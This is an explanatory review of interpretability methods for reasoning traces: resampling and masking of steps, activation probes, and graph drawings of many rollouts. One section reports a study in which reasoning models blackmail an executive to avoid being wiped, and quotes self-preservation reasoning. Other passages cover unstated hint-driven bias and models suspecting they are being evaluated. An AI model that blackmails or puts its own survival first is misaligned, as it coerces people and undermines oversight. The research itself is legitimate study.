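Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticise this measure in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. The score doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. In the example above, a sentence that lowered the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 40% would also get a positive score of 0.33. The score can also rise because the model moved from one wrong answer to another. And when a model nearly always writes the same sentence at some point, there are few different replacements to compare it with, so the estimate is noisy.

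Du and colleagues instead measure how much a step changes the chance that the model reaches a particular answer, usually the one the original trace gave. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that the change exceeds ten percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics traces were consequential with thinking mode off, and even fewer were with it on.

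A step can be logically necessary and still score zero. If, in every continuation of a trace, the model will state that each base-16 digit takes four bits, stating this fact now doesn't change the chance of any answer. Filtering out replacement sentences similar to the original only partly helps, because the model may leave the fact out of the replacement and state it in the next sentence.

### Ideas that come back

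Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing an idea repeatedly. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new continuation for the sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, compares the original outcomes only with the outcomes of continuations in which the idea never returned.

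They applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which a model manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive will wipe it at 5pm and that he is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. In some sentences in these traces, the models gave self-preservation as a reason, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

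These sentences had little measured effect on the blackmail, though anyone drawing a dependency graph would probably connect them to it. They had the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had much larger effects.

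The comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the plans. A continuation that never contains anything like "threaten to expose his affair" will almost always lack blackmail, whatever caused the model to avoid it. The same problem should inflate the self-preservation score, so its very low score is more convincing.

However, the result only concerns stating survival as a reason in the trace. The emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt, so the threat could affect the model even when the trace doesn't mention survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation occurs in current models.

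The way an experimenter changes a trace also affects the result. Earlier researchers often inserted sentences they had written themselves. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences that the model generated at the same point, selected for the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other models or other traces barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

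In one trace, the model had written that only the executive could start the wipe, using his passcode. The researchers then inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model ignored the sentence and went on writing about his keycard. In a talk in March 2026, Macar and colleagues explained that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. An experimenter who relied on doubts they wrote themselves could wrongly conclude that doubt has no influence.

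The pattern was less clear in mathematics, where handwritten insertions had no effect on the neighbouring text in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for the model's own sentences. In the blackmail scenario, the figures were 24.5% for handwritten insertions and 11.4% for the model's own. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

### Do readers see the links that matter?

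Bogdan and colleagues also measured influence between pairs of sentences. One method uses resampling to estimate how much more often a later sentence appears when the earlier one is present. This measures the total effect, including any influence that passes through the sentences in between.

The other method tries to measure a sentence's direct effect on later sentences. In a language model, each token takes in information from earlier tokens through attention. The researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, kept the rest of the trace unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence shifted. In the base-16 trace, this linked sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck the 20, to sentence 43, about the conflict with 19, and to sentence 66, which explained the mistake.

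Lee and colleagues found that, on QwQ-32B's traces for competition mathematics, such masking scores recovered ReasoningFlow's edges better than random guessing but no better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours. They conclude that the distance between steps explains most of the match.

The result could mean that the text misrepresents the computation, or that masking measures influence poorly. A language model labelled the edges in this collection, which is another source of error.

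The masking scores are open to doubt for several reasons. If a trace calculates 419,430 and later repeats the number, the model can still read the repetition when the calculation is masked, so a real dependency can look weak. The scores also pick up changes in wording that don't affect the reasoning, which probably favours nearby sentences. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that masking puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Their masking and resampling scores for pairs of sentences had an average correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial given the noise, but it is too weak for one measure to replace the other.

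Other methods also suggest that influence is hard to see in the text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from traces on simple word problems and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They showed 80 people the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four would change it if removed. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half agreed on a choice, it was right only about 40% of the time.

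One question shows what the test measures. The problem is about someone who runs 60-metre sprints, and people must choose the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model writes about what to find first. People who understand the logic may still choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, which is wrong because the model can get the length from the prompt. The test identifies what led the model to write a sentence at that point, which can differ from where the sentence got its content.

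Du and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring effects on the final answer, and they also found the text is a poor guide to those effects. In one geometry trace, a step about a possible error in the problem setup didn't change the model's chance of reaching the final answer. The chance rose from about 52% to 94% after a later step about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. A merged graph could easily put both steps in one node.

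On one test set, the best language model asked to find the consequential steps by reading the traces scored about a ninth of what was achievable given measurement noise. Models trained for the task reached about half of the achievable score on traces with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on traces with right ones. Some of the success on traces with wrong answers may come from sentences that state the final answer, which are easy to spot and often consequential in those traces.

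Together, these results make it unlikely that poor masking scores fully explain Lee and colleagues' result. The text still matters, since replacing a sentence can change the outcome completely, but the results show that a reader usually can't tell which sentences will have that effect. Lee and colleagues could test the masking explanation more directly by comparing their edges with resampling scores instead.

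### What a model's activations add

A model's internal activations seem to contain more information about which steps matter than the text does. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted as many steps as they could while the model still reached the right answer. When they used the model's activations to choose the order of deletion, 18–31% of the steps remained. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading them, 31–43% remained. Deleting in random order left 22–33%, and left fewer steps than Gemini's ranking for all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The random procedure considered every step for deletion, which may have helped it.

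They then trained probes on the activations to distinguish important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time without access to later steps. Gemini, reading the text, was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels came from the deletion procedure, which was based on internal signals and so could favour the probes, but the researchers repeated the test with other labels to check for circularity. They also left out the borderline steps.

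*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes can also predict importance scores obtained by resampling. Using probes would take much less computation than resampling, which needs hundreds of rollouts per prompt. The paper also takes the probes' success as a sign that the scores reflect the model's computation and are not artefacts of the measurement.

These probes score individual steps and don't identify which steps to connect. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the edges of a DAG (a directed graph without cycles), mainly using logic problems with known proofs. They gave a model the facts and rules along with one statement from the proof, and recorded its activations for that statement. Simple probes used these activations to estimate how deep each statement was in the proof and which statements were directly connected. The estimates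 were best in the middle layers and much worse when the model saw the statement without the facts and rules.

Activations can contain information about logical links, which makes it more likely that masking failed to find ReasoningFlow's edges because the method is weak. But the probes recover the structure of the correct proof, and a model could represent that structure without using it. To test whether Qwen3-4B uses the structure, Zhong and colleagues nudged the model's activations towards the correct graph as it wrote. The number of correct answers rose from 47 to between 63 and 73 out of 363 attempts on problems it had originally got wrong, and barely changed on problems it had originally got right.

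This is some evidence that the structure matters, but the nudge was based on the correct proof, so it may have given the model information about the solution. The main results also compare the nudged model with an unmodified one, not with one given a random nudge of the same size.

### Causes that the trace doesn't mention

A graph built from text has no node for a cause that the text leaves out. Researchers often test for such causes by adding a hint to the prompt. Macar and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They collected 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the model each question again with longer and longer opening parts of its trace.

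The model gave the hinted answer more often as the opening part got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint. A dependency graph of such a trace might contain only sensible-looking edges, because the bias is in which steps the model wrote or left out.

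Du and colleagues added a misleading cue to 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, and left it in the prompt throughout. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. In one of their examples, the answer was practically certain before the first step.

The two results seem to conflict, since the text had a growing effect in one and hardly any in the other, but the experiments used different models and questions and changed different things. When the hint is in the prompt, the model can reach the suggested answer with little help from the trace, whereas the trace is the only remaining source of bias once the hint is removed. An edge from a step to the answer can therefore be strong with one prompt and almost absent with another, even if the text of the trace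 is identical.

A model can also settle on an answer partway through a trace. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a probe that uses activations to predict, at each sentence, whether the model has made no guess, an intermediate guess or its final guess. Such a probe could mark where in a graph further steps are unlikely to affect the answer.

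### What an edge allows a reader to say

Suppose an edge runs from step A to step B. If it records order, it shows that the model wrote B directly after A, and how often. That may help to predict B, but it doesn't show that A caused B. If the edge comes from reading the trace, it shows that B uses, checks or corrects A as the text presents it. This is enough to check the argument for mistakes or to see which later claims rely on a faulty one, but it doesn't show that the model needed A to write B.

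If the edge comes from an experiment, the reader can say that changing A changed B, but should add how the experimenter changed A. For example, "When the model wrote a different sentence here, it reached 19 half as often" is a justified claim about one point in one trace. Deleting the sentence or blocking attention to it, instead of replacing it, could give a different result.

Researchers could add this kind of evidence to merged graphs by averaging over many traces. Macar and colleagues did something similar in their résumé case study, in which a model decided whether to interview job candidates. They resampled once from each sentence. For each cluster of similar sentences, they measured the average change in the chance of a "yes" after the model wrote a sentence from that cluster.

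The answer was "no" in 99% of the traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no", but that sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Variants of "the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a "yes" for all eight résumés, by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues think this sentence lowers the standard for a "yes" by making the decision about an interview rather than a job. "So maybe he's overqualified" sounds like a reason to reject someone, yet it raised the chance of a "yes" for four of the résumés by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Effects that small may be noise, but the experiment gives no support for drawing an arrow from that sentence to "no".

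## What can a drawing of the graph show, and how can it mislead?

A drawing of a merged graph can help you find passages worth reading and compare right traces with wrong ones. It can mislead because positions on the page mean little and the arrows form paths that don't occur in any single rollout. Researchers have rarely tested whether people understand reasoning better from a picture than from plain text.

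### Two drawings of many rollouts

The work that introduced semantic step clustering includes a graph of 100 gpt-oss-20b rollouts on a puzzle called "tricky sisters". The task is to find how many siblings are in a family where every brother has twice as many sisters as brothers, and every sister has one fewer brother than sisters. The answer is ten (six sisters and four brothers). The most common wrong answer is seven, which you get if you count each sister as one of her own sisters.

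Each rollout has its own colour. A green node stands for the answer 10 and a red one for 7. Yellow nodes repeat part of the prompt, and purple nodes state an answer that the model hasn't yet given as its output. With 100 colours crossing the same nodes, any one rollout is very hard to follow. A second version shows only one correct rollout, which makes it easy to follow but leaves no others to compare it with.

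Another drawing shows 150 rollouts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to follow exactly the instruction "Ignore this instruction and explain why." GPT-4o-mini classified the rollouts by whether the model suspected it was being evaluated. The drawing colors those with this suspicion red, about half of the total, and the others blue.

Some red nodes in this drawing are almost guaranteed, because a rollout counts as red based on what the model wrote in it. A step like "this looks like a test" will therefore occur almost only in red rollouts. A red region would be more interesting if the rollouts passed through it before the model mentioned a test, since it might then contain whatever made the model suspect one. The researchers offer these drawings only as context.

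### How a program decides where to put the nodes

The researchers used sfdp, a force-directed layout program from the Graphviz drawing software. Such programs treat a graph as a physical system in which all nodes repel each other and links pull their two ends together. In a standard version of the method, the forces between two nodes at distance $d$ are

$$f_{\text{pull}} = \frac{d^2}{K} \quad \text{(linked nodes only)}, \qquad f_{\text{push}} = \frac{C K^2}{d} \quad \text{(all pairs)}$$

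where $K$ sets the general spacing and $C$ the strength of the repulsion. Two linked nodes on their own would settle where the forces balance, at $d = C^{1/3}K$. In a large graph, hundreds of forces act on each node. The program moves the nodes a little at a time until they almost stop. The result depends partly on where they started, so the same graph can produce different pictures.

These forces don't depend on the direction of the arrows. The drawing would be just as correct if you rotated or mirrored it, so a node on the left doesn't necessarily come early in the traces.

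The program doesn't use the text of the steps either, so neighbouring nodes may differ in meaning. On the base-16 problem, "it lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$" and "it lies between $2^{17}$ and $2^{18}$" would probably end up side by side because both tend to follow the conversion to decimal, but only one leads to the right answer. Two nodes with nearly the same meaning could also be far apart if they occur at different stages of the traces.

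The distances in the drawing can't represent the links exactly. Suppose four nodes all have links to each other. They should all be the same distance apart, but a flat page can hold only three such points, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The best arrangement of four is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. With hundreds of nodes, the distortion gets much worse. A tight clump still suggests that its nodes have many links among themselves, but the exact distances aren't worth interpreting.

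### Paths that no rollout took

A more serious problem is the paths that merging creates, like the one in the first section's example. They would remain in a perfect layout. Suppose that 50 rollouts go from step A to step M and end in the correct answer, while another 50 go from step B to step M and end in a wrong one. The merged graph has these arrows:

- A → M (50 rollouts)
- B → M (50 rollouts)
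- M → correct (50 rollouts)
- M → wrong (50 rollouts)

Anyone following the arrows from A would conclude that half the rollouts starting there end wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid A) = P(M \mid A) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid M) = 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The true figure is zero. In these rollouts the opening step fully determines the answer, but in the graph it seems to make no difference. The graph also shows four routes through M, two of which no rollout takes.

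As forks are added to a graph, the number of routes that no rollout took can grow quickly. If a graph forks in two and rejoins ten times in a row, it contains $2^{10}$, or 1,024, routes from start to finish, but 100 rollouts can follow at most 100 of them.

Colour can fix the simple case. If rollouts with correct answers are green and the rest are red, the arrow from A to M is entirely green and the arrow from B to M is entirely red. This requires little extra data, since each arrow needs two counts instead of one. The web tool for semantic step clustering offers a similar comparison.

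But two colours aren't always enough. Suppose each of these routes has 25 rollouts:

- A → M → C → correct
- A → M → D → wrong
- B → M → C → wrong
- B → M → D → correct

Every arrow up to C or D is now half green and half red, even though the opening and the later step together determine the answer. To discover this, a reader has to select the rollouts that pass through A and see where they go after M. A tool can only do this if it stores each rollout's sequence of nodes, which takes more space than the graph itself.

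The other fix is to record one or more earlier steps in each node. M becomes two nodes, "M after A" and "M after B", and the imaginary routes disappear from both examples. This adds only one node here, but a graph with 50 kinds of step could need up to 2,500 nodes to record just one previous step, and 100 rollouts would visit most of them too rarely to reveal a pattern.

A compromise is to split a node only when its history seems to matter. A program could compare the rollouts entering M from A with those entering from B, and split M if their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. This requires enough rollouts, because with only three from each side, a perfect split between right and wrong would happen by chance one time in ten.

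### Plotting answers instead of steps

A picture can avoid imaginary routes by not having shared steps at all. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, instead plot how close a trace is to each possible answer. Their method works on multiple-choice questions. After each sentence, they calculate how likely the model would be to give each option if it answered at that point. The distance from a prefix $s$ to an option $c$ with $|c|$ tokens is

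$$d(s, c) = p(c \mid s)^{-1/|c|}$$

Zhou and colleagues then scale the distances so that they add up to one. If three single-token options have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the distances are 2, 4 and 4, which become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Every prefix is then a point with one coordinate per option. To fit the points on a page, they use t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together when it reduces data to two dimensions. Darker areas contain more prefixes. Each picture combines ten traces for each of 50 questions, with the correct option always in the first coordinate.

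In these pictures, wrong traces often gathered around a wrong answer after only 20–40% of their length, while right ones reached the correct answer in the last fifth. A calculation that doesn't use the flattened picture is consistent with this. In ordinary chain-of-thought traces, the distance to the endpoint shrank with each step by about 2.5% in wrong traces and grew by about 2.6% in right ones.

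These results are hard to interpret because the paper defines the endpoint in one place as the trace's own final state and in another as the correct answer, and the two differ when the trace is wrong. Zhou and colleagues also found that the option nearest to a partial trace matched the final option less often in wrong traces than in right ones. That's surprising if wrong traces settle on their answers sooner.

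According to the paper, its main claims don't depend on the two-dimensional picture, and two other flattening programs gave similar patterns. However, one of its checks uses positions in the picture to measure how directly traces travel from start to finish. The paper reports that more direct travel goes with higher accuracy. The correlation between the two is about 0.72 across the averages it lists for four reasoning methods, but four points are weak evidence.

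The plots for StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions, show how much shape t-SNE can add. The distances for the two options sum to one, so a single number fixes the position of each prefix, and all the prefixes would fit on a straight line. Any other two-dimensional shape in the plots comes from t-SNE.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the coordinates and used it to weight votes among traces. With up to 50 traces per question, the weighted vote exceeded 65% accuracy on StrategyQA, while an unweighted vote stayed around 30%. But random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the unweighted vote was a very poor baseline. They also tested the classifier on the questions used for the pictures. If its input also listed the correct option's distance first, it could have learned to favour traces that chose the first option.

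The method needs the model's probability for each option, which closed models generally don't provide. It also can't distinguish between strategies. On a multiple-choice version of the base-16 problem, a trace that counted digits and one that converted to decimal would be drawn at the same point if both led to the same probabilities for the options.

A drawing is more useful for catching a trace that goes wrong at the end. In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a shop had sold an appliance for 28% more than its wholesale cost, which was option B. It then wrote "The answer is C." In the drawing, the trace came very close to the correct option and then moved away. Only nine of 500 traces did this.

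The study involved no human subjects, so it doesn't show whether the pictures help anyone. Zhou and colleagues argue that the pictures save time because reading 100 traces at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes. But they didn't measure how long people take to interpret a landscape, or how often people misread one.

### Drawing one trace for a reader

The best evidence about readers comes from *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), whose system displays a single trace by DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups the lines into four phases (defining the problem, a first solution, checking and refinement, and the final answer), divides these into subphases, and writes a short summary of each.

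Felder and colleagues began with three prototypes, one of them a node-link diagram with boxes and arrows, and showed them to four experts. One expert liked the arrows, but the others preferred the alternatives. Felder and colleagues dropped the diagram because, in dense traces, following crossing links and searching around the page had no advantage over reading in a fixed direction. Four people are a very small sample, but a merged graph of 100 rollouts has far more crossings than a diagram of one trace, so the problem should be worse there.

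Two displays remained. Space-Filling Nodes shows the phases as blocks that expand when clicked, and Sequential Timeline lays them out from left to right, with lengths that match their number of steps. Eighteen people used both displays and the plain text, each with a different problem:

| | Plain text | Space-Filling Nodes | Sequential Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of summary of the model's strategy (median, 0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
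| Error in estimating the share of checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People who found where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| People who judged the final answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Workload (median, 0–100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

People estimated the share of checking much more accurately with the displays, but the displays print that share on the screen, so people only had to copy it. Their better summaries are more meaningful, although the displays also supply summaries they could have borrowed from. The time people took did not differ significantly.

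The displays also did not help people judge whether the answer was right. The questions were so easy that nearly everyone could check the answer without the trace, so a display could add little. One question asked how many clips Natalia sells altogether if she sells 48 in April and half as many in May. Harder questions could show whether a display helps people catch mistakes or makes mistakes look more convincing.

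*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighted traces helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones persuasive. It also cites a study in which people gave higher ratings but performed no better. In the study by Felder and colleagues, 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the new displays to plain text, but preference and accuracy need to be tested separately.

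*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, which keeps the steps in a row and marks the wrong ones in red. Arcs always run forward from these errors to the later steps they affect, so a reader can follow an error without searching the page. This is a sensible use of links because the tool draws only the ones needed for a particular question.

*ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws a graph of one trace at two levels. The top level has a few large nodes, such as "problem decomposition", "check" and "intermediate answer", with edges for reasoning, checking and backtracking. Opening a node shows the individual calculations and recalled facts inside it.

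They tested the system on 130 traces for which GPT-5.4 had drawn reference graphs and inserted errors, with people checking the results. Across five models used to run the system, it gave the right type to 75.0% of the top-level nodes it had matched with a reference node. The average similarity between its graphs and the reference graphs was 69.7%, which is less impressive than it sounds. The score is

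$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{Z}$$

where $d$ is the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other and $Z$ is the total number of nodes and edges in both. For two graphs with eight nodes and ten edges each, $Z$ is 36, so a score of 69.7% means about 11 changes. A graph with all the right nodes and every edge in the wrong place would still score at least 44%.

ReasoningLens also marks errors in the trace. Its overall F1 was between 66.3% and 82.3%, depending on the model running it, but only 34.6% to 60.3% for logical errors, so a reader who trusts an unmarked node could easily miss faulty logic. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the tool with this benchmark and a case study, but did not test whether readers do better with the graph.

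*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) turns model output into flowcharts. It supports six reasoning methods, including Tree of Thoughts, and can condense a long reasoning trace into labelled boxes. When it draws several traces for one question, it keeps them separate until a majority vote joins them at the answer. Every route in the drawing is therefore one that a trace took, but the drawing doesn't show which steps the traces share.

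People evaluated ReasonGraph only by rating it from 1 to 5. It scored 4.65 for functionality, compared with 1.65 for plain text, and 4.75 for usability, compared with 4.7. Functionality included the variety of models and reasoning methods on offer, so the large gap is weak evidence about the flowcharts. The raters didn't have to find any errors, so their ratings don't support the paper's claim that the system helps people identify them.

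### What a drawing is good for

A drawing of a merged graph is most useful for deciding what to read. A node that joins two otherwise separate regions could be a step that different strategies share, or a bad merge of unrelated sentences. Reading the node's contents usually shows which. The web tool for semantic step clustering also lets users search for nodes by how mixed their outcomes are, which is quicker than scanning the drawing for nodes to read.

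Comparing correct and incorrect rollouts can suggest where they diverge, though some differences will be due to chance. If half of all rollouts are correct, five chosen at random will all be correct or all be incorrect about 6% of the time. A graph with 200 nodes, each visited by five rollouts, would therefore have about 12 nodes in a single colour even if no step was related to whether the answer was correct.

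Arrows that lead back to earlier nodes are easy to spot and may mean the model is checking its work. Merging can also create cycles, so a reader should open at least one rollout to see whether the model really returned to the step.

A drawing can't show that one step caused another, as the previous section explained. It also can't show that the map is complete, because a sample can easily miss a rare route. If a route doesn't appear in 100 rollouts, its true share could still be as high as about 3%. This matters most when you are looking for a rare route, such as a trace in which the model plans to deceive someone.

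### Checks for a reader

Anyone shown a picture of this kind can ask about the following:

1. **Number of rollouts.** Find out how many rollouts the picture contains and how many pass through the part that interests you. A striking branch may consist of two or three.
2. **Unit of text.** A node may stand for a clause, a paragraph or a whole strategy. The same traces can look tangled with small units and tidy with large ones.
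3. **Merging rule.** Ask what made two pieces of text count as the same step, then read a few nodes, including the largest. Check whether anyone followed the route you're looking at from start to finish.
4. **Null comparison.** Layout programs can produce clumps and branches from random graphs too. One test is to hide the real drawing among 19 drawings of shuffled data and ask someone who hasn't seen it to pick the odd one out. A guess would be right one time in 20.
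5. **Second sample.** Ask for a drawing of new rollouts on the same prompt, with matching nodes in the same places. Otherwise the layout program may rearrange the page and make two similar graphs look different.
6. **Prediction on unseen traces.** The graph should help to forecast rollouts that played no part in building it. Neither of the prompts drawn by the developers of semantic step clustering has passed this check, because their forecasts covered other prompts.
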